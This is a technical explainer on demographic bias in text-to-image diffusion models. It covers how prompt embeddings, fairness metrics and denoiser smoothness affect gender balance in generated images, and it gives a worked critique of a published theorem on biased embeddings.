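# Biased Prompt Embeddings and Demographic Balance in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models

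## What decides who appears when a prompt does not say?

A text-to-image model is a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, called prompts. Most of the well-known ones, such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it bit by bit until a picture is left. The prompt "a photo of a nurse" gives no gender, age or skin colour, so the model fills these in. Over a few hundred pictures, some kinds of people clearly appear more often than others.

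A neutral prompt names no demographic attribute. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models on 3,217 neutral prompts, generating 200 images per prompt with each model. The prompts covered everyday activities, places and objects, as well as all 575 occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists, and each came in five wordings ("a person", "someone", "a colleague" and so on). An object detector found the people in each image, and a language model that also takes images labelled each cropped figure as female, male or unclear. Without cropping, the model might have guessed gender from the background, such as a kitchen. The team dropped images that showed nobody of clear gender or showed both men and women, which left 2,293,295 of about 3.2 million images.

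Averaged over the five models, the people generated for nursing jobs were about 96% female, compared with about 1% for construction jobs and about 0% for installer jobs. Activities were more balanced, though baby care was still about 88% women and mowing 3%. Prompts that paired a person with an object were the least skewed, with most near 40% women. Occupations are therefore an extreme case, and most research on bias in these models uses them.

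These labels describe how a figure looks. A generated nurse doesn't correspond to a real person, so a label can only be right or wrong about how viewers would perceive the figure. Girrbach and colleagues therefore write of perceived gender. They used only two categories, partly because current models produce no distinct features that would mark a figure as non-binary. Race labels also describe perceived appearance. In this literature, "women" means figures that a labeller reads as women, and automatic labellers make errors.

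The skew also depends on the rest of the prompt. For some models, adding one trait word is enough to change who appears, even if the word doesn't name a group. *HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scored eight models on gender, age and race together, on a scale where 1 means that every category appears equally often. It compared plain prompts about "a person" with prompts that added a trait word such as "professional", "gentle" or "poor". SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model from 2023, was the most even of the eight on the plain prompts, at 0.82. On the trait prompts, its 10th-percentile score was 0.29, lower than all but one of the others. FLUX.1-dev hardly changed, from 0.69 to 0.67.

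### From the prompt to the picture

The software first splits "a photo of a nurse" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. A neural network called the text encoder processes the tokens together and outputs a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Some systems also use a single pooled vector for the whole prompt. These vectors make up the prompt embedding, which is the only information about the prompt that the rest of the system receives.

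The system then generates noise, a grid of random numbers. In most current systems, the grid represents the image in compressed form, and a decoder turns it into pixels at the end. A second network, the denoising network, takes in the grid, the current noise level and the prompt embedding, and estimates how to make the grid less noisy. The sampler adjusts the grid slightly based on that estimate and repeats the process, typically tens of times.

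*i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to build text-to-image diffusion models, describes several ways the embedding can enter this loop. In a cross-attention model, the cross-attention layers let each patch of the image draw on the token vectors. In a dual-stream model such as Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a design called the multimodal diffusion transformer (MM-DiT), text tokens and image tokens attend to each other in the same layers.

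What the denoising network estimates has a name in statistics, the score. Write $x$ for the noisy image, $y$ for the prompt embedding, and $q_t(x \mid y)$ for the probability density of $x$ at noise level $t$, given the prompt. The network's estimate $s_t$ is then

$$s_t(x, y) \approx \nabla_x \ln q_t(x \mid y).$$

The score is the direction in which a small change to the noisy image would raise its log-probability fastest. If we think of probability as height, the prompt "a photo of a nurse" gives a landscape with one group of hills for pictures of female nurses and another for pictures of male nurses, and the score points uphill from the noisy image's position. Most leading systems now train with a variant called flow matching, in which the network estimates a velocity instead of a score, but the prompt embedding plays the same role in both.

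The text encoder ordinarily gives the same output for the same prompt, so a thousand images of "a photo of a nurse" share one prompt embedding and differ only in their noise. If one image shows a woman and the next a man, the difference comes from the noise, while the embedding affects how likely each result is. Bias in an embedding is therefore a matter of one fixed position, whereas demographic balance is a property of the distribution of images that the denoising network produces from that embedding and varying noise.

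### Where the embeddings come from

The text encoder is usually trained separately from the image model. Early models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 used CLIP, which OpenAI trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images so that a caption and its picture receive similar vectors. Later models added T5, a Google language model trained only on text. FLUX.1 uses both, as *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) describes. Most recently, according to Zeng and colleagues, developers have moved to general language models and vision-language models. The encoders have also grown. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) lists 354 million parameters for a CLIP text encoder, 4.7 billion for the large T5 encoder and 7 to 9 billion for the language models it tested.

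Developers often freeze the encoder, leaving its parameters unchanged while the denoising network trains. *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes this choice to savings in computation and memory. The encoder therefore keeps any association between "nurse" and "woman" that it learned from its own training data. CLIP's training data includes pictures of nurses, while T5's includes only sentences about them, so there is no particular reason to expect the association to be equally strong in both encoders.

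In their survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) call the encoder the first entry point for bias. They argue that if it ties "doctor" mainly to men, it restricts the images before image generation starts. "Restricts" may be too strong, because the denoising network trains with the encoder's vectors as its input and real pictures as its target. In principle, the network could learn to generate a mixed set of nurses from a "nurse" vector that leans towards women, provided that it can distinguish this vector from the one for "female nurse".

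### Two senses of a biased embedding

To say that an embedding leans, one needs a measure of nearness. The usual one is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}.$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The alternative is ordinary straight-line distance, $\|u - v\|$. For vectors of length 1, which is how CLIP embeddings are normally compared, the two carry the same information, because $\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v)$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "nurse" has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with "female nurse" and 0.90 with "male nurse". The distances are then about 0.32 and 0.45. (When the embedding is a sequence with one vector per token, there is a further choice to make about what to compare, since "a photo of a male nurse" has more tokens than "a photo of a nurse". Comparing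 pooled vectors is one way out.)

The idea that such geometry can hold a social bias is older than text-to-image diffusion models. "Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2016) studied it in word embeddings, where each word has a single vector. *Bias Begets Bias* (Kuchlous, Li and Wang, 2024) credits the 2016 paper with the first demonstration of gender bias in word embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a direction in the space that corresponds to gender and measured how far occupation words project along it. A word with a large projection towards the female end counts as female-biased, even though its dictionary meaning has nothing to do with gender. They also proposed ways to remove the bias.

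Kuchlous and colleagues did without the assumption that a single gender direction exists. They compared whole prompts instead. Let $b$ be a neutral prompt, let $a + b$ be the attributed prompt (the same prompt with an attribute added, as in "a photo of a male nurse"), and let $e$ be the function that maps prompts to embeddings. The embedding of $b$ is ε-close to the attribute $a$ if

$$\|e(a + b) - e(b)\| \le \varepsilon.$$

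When ε is tiny this is a demanding condition. "Nurse" and "female nurse" have to be almost the same point.

People who call an embedding biased mostly mean something weaker, namely that "nurse" lies nearer to "female nurse" than to "male nurse", by whatever margin. This is the sense of unequal distances. It is also a close relative of the 2016 measure. Write $n$, $f$ and $m$ for the embeddings of the neutral, female and male prompts. If $f$ and $m$ have the same length, then

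$$\|n - m\|^2 - \|n - f\|^2 = 2\, n \cdot (f - m),$$

so the neutral prompt lies nearer to the female one exactly when it has a positive projection on the direction from male to female.

"Unbiased" might mean that the neutral prompt is equally far from every group, or only that it does not practically coincide with one of them, and a claim about unbiased embeddings can be true in one sense and false in the other. In the invented example, the distances were 0.32 and 0.45, which are unequal, but the embedding is far from ε-close to either prompt for an ε of 0.01. Conversely, an encoder that barely distinguished gender would put all three prompts within ε of each other and could still keep the two distances equal. Kuchlous and colleagues blur this distinction a little when they write that common embedding biases satisfy ε-closeness with small ε. They explain this as the neutral prompt lying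 closer to one attribute than to others, but one distance can be smaller than another without being within a small ε.

### What counts as balanced images

For a single prompt, representational balance means that each group makes up at least a stated share of the images, for instance at least 30% women and at least 30% men. Kuchlous and colleagues define it formally using total variation, a distance between probability distributions. Researchers disagree on how to choose the share. Smith and colleagues distinguish studies that aim for equal shares from those that aim for real-world proportions, such as those in labour statistics.

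The choice of standard matters a great deal for nurses. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) uses figures in which 87% of registered nurses in the United States are female. The 96% that Girrbach and colleagues found for nursing jobs is therefore a modest overshoot compared with the workforce, but a severe imbalance compared with an even split. The choice hardly matters for scientists, because women make up 48% of them in the workforce, which is close to half. Gupta and Brown tested four generations of Stable Diffusion, and between 1% and 18% of the scientists in their images were women, far below both standards.

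If the target is equal shares, a convenient summary is the Fairness Score. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, write it as

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_{d=1}^{D} \left| p_d - \frac{1}{D} \right|}{2\left(1 - \frac{1}{D}\right)},$$

where $D$ is the number of groups and $p_d$ is the share of group $d$. The sum adds up how far each share is from equal, and the denominator is the largest value that the sum can take, so $F$ runs from 0 (everyone belongs to one group) to 1 (equal shares). Take two groups split 70/30. Each share is 0.2 away from 0.5, so the sum is 0.4. The denominator is $2 \times (1 - 0.5) = 1$, and $F = 0.6$. With two groups $F$ is always twice the smaller share.

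$F$ is not interchangeable with the HoloFair scores above, which Chen and colleagues build from entropy. The same 70/30 split has a normalised entropy of 0.88, so a score that looks good on that scale can come from a fairly lopsided set of images.

Onoda and colleagues compute $F$ on pooled shares, which they count after combining the images from all their test prompts. Pooled balance is much weaker than balance for each prompt. A model that drew every nurse as a woman and every carpenter as a man would score a perfect 1 on the pooled images from these two prompts but 0 on each prompt separately. If each prompt contributes the same number of images, the pooled score can never be lower than the average of the scores for each prompt.

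Real systems come surprisingly close to this caricature. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 images with two commercial systems, using four phrases that most people would treat as synonyms. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produced 93.7% women and GPT Image 1.5 produced 70.6% men. Put all the images together and the split is 61.5% women to 38.5% men, an $F$ of 0.77, although the two systems on their own score about 0.13 and 0.59. The GPT figure is itself an average over very different prompts:

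| Prompt to GPT Image 1.5 | Men | $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 0.02 |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 0.16 |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 0.73 |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.55 |

The mean of the last column is about 0.36, well below the pooled 0.59. Balestri treated both systems as black boxes, so the figures show how much a change of wording can do but not which component is responsible. In the open models that Girrbach and colleagues tested, however, swapping "a person" for "someone" or "a colleague" produced no significant skew.

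Scoring each prompt separately requires many images. A generator that drew men and women with equal probability would average only about 0.80 on $F$ when scored on 16 images at a time, because small samples are rarely split evenly. When there are more groups, a small sample can miss some groups entirely. Onoda and colleagues calculate that a perfectly even generator would show all five of their perceived-race categories in 86% of 16-image batches. The unmodified Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium did so for 9% of prompts, a gap far too large for sample size to explain.

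## How does the position of a prompt's embedding affect the images?

The denoising network receives the prompt embedding afresh at every sampling step and in many of its layers. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and other early models use a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image grid through a series of layers and then enlarges it again. Here the text enters through cross-attention layers, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, introduced for this purpose. Each such layer computes queries from the image, and keys and values from the text:

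$$Q = \varphi(x)\,W_Q, \qquad K = y\,W_K, \qquad V = y\,W_V,$$

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V.$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the layer's current representation of the noisy image, with one row per patch, and $y$ is the prompt embedding, with one row per token. Training sets the three $W$ matrices, and $d$ is the length of a query. Each entry of $QK^\top$ measures how well one patch's query matches one token's key. The softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1. Each patch therefore receives a weighted average of the value vectors, as *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) explains, and the layer uses this average to update the patch. The patches change from layer to layer, but they don't change the token vectors, which stay as the encoder made them.

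The network uses $y$ only through $yW_K$ and $yW_V$. If the embeddings of "nurse" and "female nurse" differ by a small vector $\delta$, their keys differ by $\delta W_K$, and training can make $W_K$ enlarge or shrink that difference. So a cosine similarity of 0.95 between the encoder's outputs doesn't determine how similar the two prompts' keys and values are in the layers that generate the image.

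### Joint attention

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX replace the U-Net with an MM-DiT. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) argued that feeding a fixed text representation into the network is not ideal. Their design joins the text tokens and image patches into one sequence before each attention step. Text and image keep separate weight matrices because their embeddings are quite different. According to *Untwisting RoPE* (2026), FLUX also has blocks in which text and image share the same matrices.

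In joint attention, the attention matrix has four parts: text to text, text to image, image to text and image to image. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) identifies the part that compares image queries with text keys as the pathway by which the prompt affects the image. This part serves the same function as cross-attention. But in a cross-attention layer, an image patch must spread all its weight over the text tokens, while in joint attention the weights still sum to 1 but cover image patches too, so a patch can give most of its weight to the rest of the image and little to the prompt.

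The text tokens also change as they pass through the network, so the encoder's output is only their starting position. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) infers that they come to hold information about the current state of the image. After a few layers, the vector for "nurse" may therefore differ between two runs of the same prompt.

A prompt has several starting positions in Stable Diffusion 3 because the model takes its text embeddings from two CLIP encoders and T5 (*Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer*, 2025). The embedding of "nurse" could lean towards "female nurse" in one encoder and hardly at all in another. Esser and colleagues also feed in a pooled vector separately, which adjusts the layers' activity together with the noise level. This vector keeps only coarse information about the prompt, so the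 network also needs the token sequence.

### Why a perfect denoiser would ignore position

There is a good argument that none of this geometry should matter, and it comes straight from the training loss. Training takes a captioned picture $x_0$ whose caption has the embedding $y$, adds Gaussian noise to get $x$, and penalises the network by

$$L(s) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| s_t(x, y) - \nabla_x \ln q_t(x \mid x_0) \big\|^2 .$$

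The target is easy to compute, since $q_t(x \mid x_0)$ is just a Gaussian centred on a scaled copy of the clean picture, and the target points from the noisy image back towards that centre. But many clean pictures could lie behind the same noisy one. Under squared error the best single answer is the average of the possible targets, weighted by how likely each picture is given $x$ and $y$. Bayes' rule supplies the weights:

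$$s_t^*(x, y) = \int \nabla_x \ln q_t(x \mid x_0)\, \frac{q_t(x \mid x_0)\, p(x_0 \mid y)}{q_t(x \mid y)}\, dx_0 .$$

Since $\nabla \ln q = \nabla q / q$, one factor cancels and the gradient moves outside the integral:

$$s_t^*(x, y) = \frac{\nabla_x \int q_t(x \mid x_0)\, p(x_0 \mid y)\, dx_0}{q_t(x \mid y)} = \nabla_x \ln q_t(x \mid y).$$

The right-hand side depends on $p(x_0 \mid y)$, the pictures that the training data pair with the prompt. The embedding $y$ serves only as a label that says which prompt is meant. Anyone could shuffle all the embeddings, or move "nurse" to within a hair's breadth of "female nurse", and the best possible network would generate the same images as before, provided that no two prompts ended up with the same embedding. If half the nurses in the training pictures are women, half the generated nurses will be women. (If 90% are women, so are 90% of the generated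 ones. The argument gives no protection against skewed data.)

*Drift Estimation for Stochastic Differential Equations with Denoising Diffusion Models* (2026) expresses the same score in terms of the average of the clean pictures that could lie behind a noisy one. If the training set has equal numbers of male and female nurses, then under very heavy noise this average is a blur of men and women in equal parts. As the noise falls, the visible shapes fit some training pictures better than others, and the average moves towards one person.

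Batzolis, Schönlieb and colleagues (2021) proved in *Conditional Image Generation with Score-Based Diffusion Models* that this practical loss has the same minimiser as matching the true conditional score. People had already been using the loss successfully without a proof. The result also holds for flow matching. Pfrommer, Dou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your Conditional Diffusion Model Actually Denoising?* that the ideal solution there decouples across conditions, so each prompt is a separate problem and neighbouring prompts have no influence on it.

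The argument is sound, but how well it applies to real models depends on how closely they meet its premises. The argument assumes that distinct prompts have distinct embeddings, that the network is flexible enough to represent any score function, and that each prompt has many pictures. Batzolis and colleagues show convergence to the true score only as the number of samples goes to infinity.

### Merged prompts and unstated attributes

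Suppose that an encoder gives "nurse" and "female nurse" exactly the same embedding. The training data contain 1,000 pictures for each prompt, and women appear in half of the "nurse" pictures and all of the "female nurse" pictures. Even a perfect denoiser can then learn only one score for both prompts, that of the pooled 2,000 pictures, 1,500 of which show women. Both prompts therefore produce 75% women. This skews "nurse" towards women and makes one in four "female nurse" images show a man. A tester who looks only at neutral prompts would miss the second error.

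Exact mergers are presumably rare, and near-mergers are a matter of degree. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (2023) describes MultiMon, a system that generates prompts which CLIP encodes almost alike although they mean different things. A manual check suggested caution once the similarity of two prompts passes 0.88, because the images then become more likely to mismatch the text. The threshold depends on the model, and the paper concedes the point of the ideal-denoiser argument: as long as two embeddings aren't identical, a downstream system could in principle use the small difference. (The invented similarities for "nurse" used earlier, 0.95 and 0.90, would both be in the danger zone. Prompts that differ by one adjective easily can be.)

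An encoder can also add something that the prompt leaves out. If the vector for "nurse" has a positive projection on the direction from male to female, it contains some of what the vector for "female nurse" contains. A perfect denoiser would learn from the nurse pictures to disregard this component. A real one has also been trained on "actress", "a woman reading" and many other captions that share the component and always come with pictures of women. The simplest rule that fits all of those captions is that the component goes with women, so the denoiser has to learn from the nurse pictures that "nurse" is an exception.

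*BIASMAP* (Chakraborty, Faklaris and colleagues, 2025) looked for associations of this kind inside Stable Diffusion models. While a model generates an image from a prompt such as a profession, the method computes an attention map for a word that isn't in the prompt, such as a gender term, by combining the image's queries with that word's keys. It then takes the strongest regions of this map and the profession's map, and divides the area they share by the total area they cover. A high value means that the two terms act on the same patches. This is decent evidence that an unstated attribute is available to the network at the relevant place, but rather weak evidence of skew, because "nurse" and "woman" should both match the part of the image where the person stands, even in a model that draws men and women equally often.

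It is unclear how much of the text encoder's contribution comes from combining the words of a prompt. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) replaced full prompt embeddings with contextless ones, which leave out the effect of a prompt's words on one another, and used two vision-language models to compare the resulting images. For FLUX.1, the judges preferred the full embedding for only 34% to 46% of captions of everyday photos and 41% to 63% of the DrawBench test prompts, depending on the judge and the type of contextless embedding. The denoising network in these models apparently does much of the combining itself. However, any gender bias in the vector for the single word "nurse" would remain after the replacement, and the judges compared the images in general rather than counting the men and women in them.

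### Smooth networks borrow from neighbours

The training set falls far short of the requirement that each prompt have many pictures. Long captions scraped from the web are mostly unique, so a typical caption is paired with exactly one picture. A denoiser that fit this training set perfectly would reproduce that picture whenever it was given the caption. The loss does not constrain the network's output for prompts that never occurred in training, so the images a model generates for a new prompt must depend on how it interpolates between the prompts it has seen.

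Neural networks fill that space smoothly: a small change in the input tends to produce a small change in the output. For a prompt with little data this is a help, because pictures of similar prompts stand in for the missing ones. Tang, Lin and Yang (2024), in *Conditional Diffusion Models are Minimax-Optimal and Manifold-Adaptive for Conditional Distribution Estimation*, speak of borrowing information across conditions, and their theory measures how much it helps. They assume that the density of images changes smoothly with both image and condition, and give each its own smoothness index. Write $D_x$ and $\alpha_x$ for the dimension and smoothness on the image side, $D_y$ and $\alpha_y$ for those on the condition side, and $n$ for the number of training pairs. Up to logarithmic factors, the total variation distance between the learned and the true distribution, averaged over conditions, is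 then at most of order

$$n^{-1/\left(2 + D_y/\alpha_y + D_x/\alpha_x\right)} .$$

The condition increases the amount of data needed through the term $D_y/\alpha_y$. If $D_y = 4$ and the image term is also 4, then with $\alpha_y = 1$ the exponent is 1/10, and halving the bound takes $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as much data. With $\alpha_y = 4$, the exponent is 1/7, and halving the bound takes 128 times as much. Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, which would make the bound useless if they all counted. But Tang and colleagues also show that, under a different distance between distributions, the bound depends only on the intrinsic dimension, meaning the dimension of the smaller set on which the conditions lie.

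An earlier analysis, *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), used a single smoothness index for the image and condition together. *An Overview of Diffusion Models* (Chen, Mei and colleagues, 2024), a survey from the same spring, listed smoothness specific to the condition as an open direction. Tang and colleagues' separate index is a step in that direction.

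These theorems guarantee less about demographic balance than they seem to. Their error is an average over prompts, so the images for a rare prompt can be far off without changing the average much. They also assume that the true distribution of images changes gradually as the embedding moves. Gender words are about the worst case for that assumption, because "nurse" and "female nurse" are close in embedding space, yet the share of women should jump from half to nearly all. The theory permits a steep change, but the hidden constants get worse as the change gets steeper, and a network that favors gradual changes will tend to smooth it out. Kuchlous and colleagues formally assume gradual change, as a Lipschitz condition on the score, and derive their theorem on biased embeddings from it.

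Pfrommer and colleagues derived the form of this smoothing. Their first result assumes that the training conditions are a few separate points on a line, and that the network fits all of them exactly while curving as little as possible in between. At a new point, the network then outputs a weighted combination of what it learned at the training points, with weights that depend only on the condition. With two training points, this is linear interpolation. In this setting, only prompts without their own training data get outputs mixed from those of other prompts.

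The second result covers conditions spread evenly over a region, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on curvature. The output at each condition, even one with its own data, is a local average of the ideal outputs around it. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the neighbourhood being averaged shrinks to a single point, which recovers the perfect denoiser. In the formula, the neighbourhood's width scales as $\lambda^{1/4}$, so a penalty 10,000 times weaker narrows it only tenfold.

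The experiments behind this used small U-Nets that generated handwritten digits, items of clothing and paths through a maze. For the digits and clothing, the models were conditioned on a position on a two-dimensional map of the images, which stood in for a text embedding. The models consistently departed from ideal denoising. Larger models departed slightly less, with diminishing returns, and more training data sometimes increased the departure. On a synthetic data set simple enough to solve by hand, the weighted-combination formula predicted the network's samples well, but results on photographs of faces were much noisier. The measure of departure compares a model with an ideal denoiser for the model's own outputs, so a model could score badly and still get the proportions of men and women right. The work makes it plausible that conditional diffusion models generally borrow, but it doesn't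 show borrowing between "nurse" and "female nurse".

Evidence from full-size text-to-image models is older and less direct. *Investigating Prompt Engineering in Diffusion Models* compared images before and after adding modifiers to a prompt.

A 2022 paper found that the further a modifier moved the prompt's CLIP embedding, the more the image changed on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference between images. Distances from a separate sentence encoder tracked the changes less well, probably because the image model was trained on CLIP embeddings. The correlation with CLIP distance proves little, because prompts with similar meanings have similar pictures in the training data, and even a perfect denoiser would reproduce that pattern. The sentence encoder's weaker correlation is more informative because it suggests that CLIP's particular geometry affects the images beyond the general meaning of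 the prompt.

### A worked example of borrowing

Suppose that the training pictures for "nurse" are half women and half men, that all pictures for "female nurse" show women, and that all pictures for "male nurse" show men. "Nurse" lies nearer to "female nurse". The network can't fully separate the three prompts, so when it learns what to do for "nurse" it effectively trains on a blend, with a weight of 0.6 on the pictures for "nurse", 0.3 on those for "female nurse" and 0.1 on those for "male nurse". By the derivation above, the best it can do is to learn the score of that blend, and the share of women it generates is

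$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.60 .$$

The skew comes from position alone, since the data for "nurse" are balanced. Now let $w$ be the weight on the prompt's own pictures, and keep splitting the rest three to one. The share of women becomes

$$0.5\,w + 0.75\,(1 - w) = 0.5 + 0.25\,(1 - w),$$

so the excess over one half shrinks in proportion to $1 - w$ and disappears at $w = 1$, where the perfect denoiser is back.

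The networks that Pfrommer and colleagues describe combine outputs rather than blend pictures. This amounts to averaging scores with fixed weights, which gives the score of a product of the densities, each raised to the power of its weight, and not the score of a mixture. For two groups, this averages the log-odds. Suppose that one picture in 100 for each attributed prompt shows the other gender (with none at all, the product would be zero everywhere), and that the three prompts differ only in their gender shares. Weights of 0.6 on the evenly split prompt, 0.3 on the women prompt and 0.1 on the men prompt then give log-odds of $0.3 \ln 99 - 0.1 \ln 99 \approx 0.92$, or about 71% women, compared with 60% for a mixture.

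| Weight on "nurse" pictures | Women, blended pictures | Women, averaged scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 67.5% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 52.5% | 56% |
| 0.99 | 50.3% | 50.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

The last column is only a rough guide because it holds at a single noise level. Sampling passes through many noise levels, and the averaged scores across them don't form one consistent denoising process. Both columns end at 50%, but a moderate amount of borrowing is considerably more harmful when scores are averaged.

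The weights depend on the number of pictures for each prompt as well as on distance. In the invented example from before, the squared distances are 0.10 to "female nurse" and 0.20 to "male nurse". If a picture's influence falls to a third for every 0.10 of squared distance, then 200 pictures for "nurse" and 300 for each of the other two prompts have effective counts of 200, 100 and 33, which give the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With 6,000 pictures for "nurse", the blended share of women drops to 50.5%. With only 20, it rises to 72%. A lean in the embedding that is nearly harmless for a common prompt is therefore serious for a rare one.

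The number of pictures for the neighbours matters just as much. Caption writers may well mention gender more often when it is unusual, so "male nurse" could be more common than "female nurse". If there are 200 pictures for "nurse", 300 for "female nurse" and 900 for "male nurse", with effective counts of 200, 100 and 100 respectively, the network generates 50% women even though "nurse" is closer to "female nurse". If "male nurse" is moved in to the same distance as "female nurse", the embedding is unbiased in the sense of equal distances, but the share of women falls to 33%.

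## What has been proved about biased embeddings and balanced images?

The borrowing weights in these examples are invented, and nobody seems to have measured them in a full-size model, so a proof that embedding bias causes image bias can't rely on them. Kuchlous and colleagues instead assume a single limit, $L$, on how fast the denoising network's output can change as the prompt embedding changes. Their Theorem 4.5 shows that if the embedding of "nurse" nearly coincides with that of "female nurse", the two prompts produce nearly the same images, so the images for "nurse" can't be balanced. The theorem is correct but probably applies to very few real prompts. *LightFair* (2025), a paper on debiasing the text encoder, presents a much stronger theorem, that the images are balanced exactly when certain embedding distances are equal. This result would apply widely, but its proof assumes most of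 the conclusion.

### Balance as overlap between sets of images

Theorem 4.5 compares distributions of images by total variation. For two distributions $p$ and $q$,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \max_A \, |p(A) - q(A)| = 1 - \int \min(p, q),$$

where $A$ ranges over all sets of images. The value is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no images in common. If $A$ is the set of pictures that show women, the formula tells us that two prompts can't differ in their share of women by more than their total variation.

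Write $p_b$ for the images from a neutral prompt $b$, and $p_{a_i+b}$ for the images from the same prompt with attribute $a_i$ added. Under Definition 4.2, a model is representationally balanced, with target shares $v_i > 0$, if

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_b, p_{a_i+b}) \le 1 - v_i \quad \text{for every group } i.$$

Suppose 30% of the "nurse" images follow exactly the distribution for "male nurse" and the other 70% show only women. The total variation distance between the two prompts' image distributions is then 0.7, which meets a target share of 0.3. The definition needs no classifier to label the images, since the model's own pictures for "male nurse" define the group.

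A drawback of this definition is that it compares whole images, not just groups. Kuchlous and colleagues give an example with three possible images. The neutral prompt produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the attributed prompt with probabilities 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The total variation is 0.5, so the model meets a target of 0.5, although the neutral prompt produces the group's two images in quite different proportions. A model can also fail the definition despite an even headcount. This would happen if "nurse" gave women in hospital corridors half the time while "female nurse" gave only studio portraits, because the two sets of images would hardly overlap.

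### The assumptions and the statement

Assumption 4.3 is the limit on the network. For every noisy image $x$, noise level $t$ and pair of embeddings $y$ and $y'$,

$$\| s_t(x, y) - s_t(x, y') \| \le L \, \| y - y' \| .$$

Mathematically, the score is $L$-Lipschitz in the embedding. Theorists commonly assume this for the noisy image, but less often for the prompt. Kuchlous and colleagues compare the assumption to an individual fairness rule that similar people receive similar treatment. The comparison is a little awkward, because a good model should treat "nurse" and "female nurse" differently however similar their embeddings are.

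Assumption 4.4 requires the groups to be distinct. There must be a number $\varepsilon$, greater than zero and smaller than half the lowest target share, such that

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_{a_i+b}, p_{a_j+b}) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

for any two different attributes. Pictures for "male nurse" and "female nurse" must barely overlap. This is easy to accept for two perceived genders and harder for categories that shade into each other, such as neighbouring age bands.

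The theorem then supposes that the neutral prompt's embedding lies very close to the embedding for one attribute, $a_1$:

$$\| e(b) - e(a_1 + b) \| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{T}\, L},$$

where $T$ is the length of the denoising process. It concludes that

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_b, p_{a_1+b}) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{TV}(p_b, p_{a_j+b}) \ge 1 - 2\varepsilon > 1 - \min_i v_i \quad \text{for } j \ne 1 .$$

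The second inequality in the published statement has $a_1$ where it should have $a_j$, as it does in the proof. As printed, the same quantity would have to be at most $\varepsilon$ and at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$, which is impossible for any $\varepsilon$ below one third.

### The proof

In continuous time, the sampler that the theorem describes follows a stochastic differential equation,

$$dX_t = \{ X_t + 2 s(X_t, y) \}\, dt + \sqrt{2}\, dB_t ,$$

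in which the first term, the drift, moves the image in a definite direction and the second adds fresh random noise. Run it once with the embedding of "nurse" and once with that of "female nurse". Both processes start from the same distribution of noise and differ only in the score.

Girsanov's theorem bounds how easily an observer could tell two such processes apart. It does so in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the two probabilities. At this noise strength, the divergence is at most a quarter of the mean squared difference between the drifts, added up over time. The drifts differ by twice the difference in scores, so the factors cancel. (Kuchlous and colleagues quote the theorem without the quarter, which would leave a stray factor of 4, but the sharper version gives exactly the bound they use.) With $d$ for the distance between the two embeddings,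 Assumption 4.3 yields

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_b, p_{a_1+b}) \le \int_0^T \mathbb{E}\, \| s_t(x_t, e(b)) - s_t(x_t, e(a_1+b)) \|^2 \, dt \le T L^2 d^2 .$$

Pinsker's inequality turns a KL divergence into a total variation:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_b, p_{a_1+b}) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathrm{KL}(p_b, p_{a_1+b})} \le L d \sqrt{T/2} .$$

The published proof drops the half and uses the looser bound $\sqrt{T} L d$, which is at most $\varepsilon$ by hypothesis. Keeping the half would allow a distance about 1.4 times as large.

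The rest is the triangle inequality. "Nurse" is within $\varepsilon$ of "female nurse", and "female nurse" is at least $1 - \varepsilon$ from "male nurse", so

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_b, p_{a_j+b}) \ge (1 - \varepsilon) - \varepsilon = 1 - 2\varepsilon .$$

Since $\varepsilon$ is less than half the lowest target share, this exceeds what Definition 4.2 allows.

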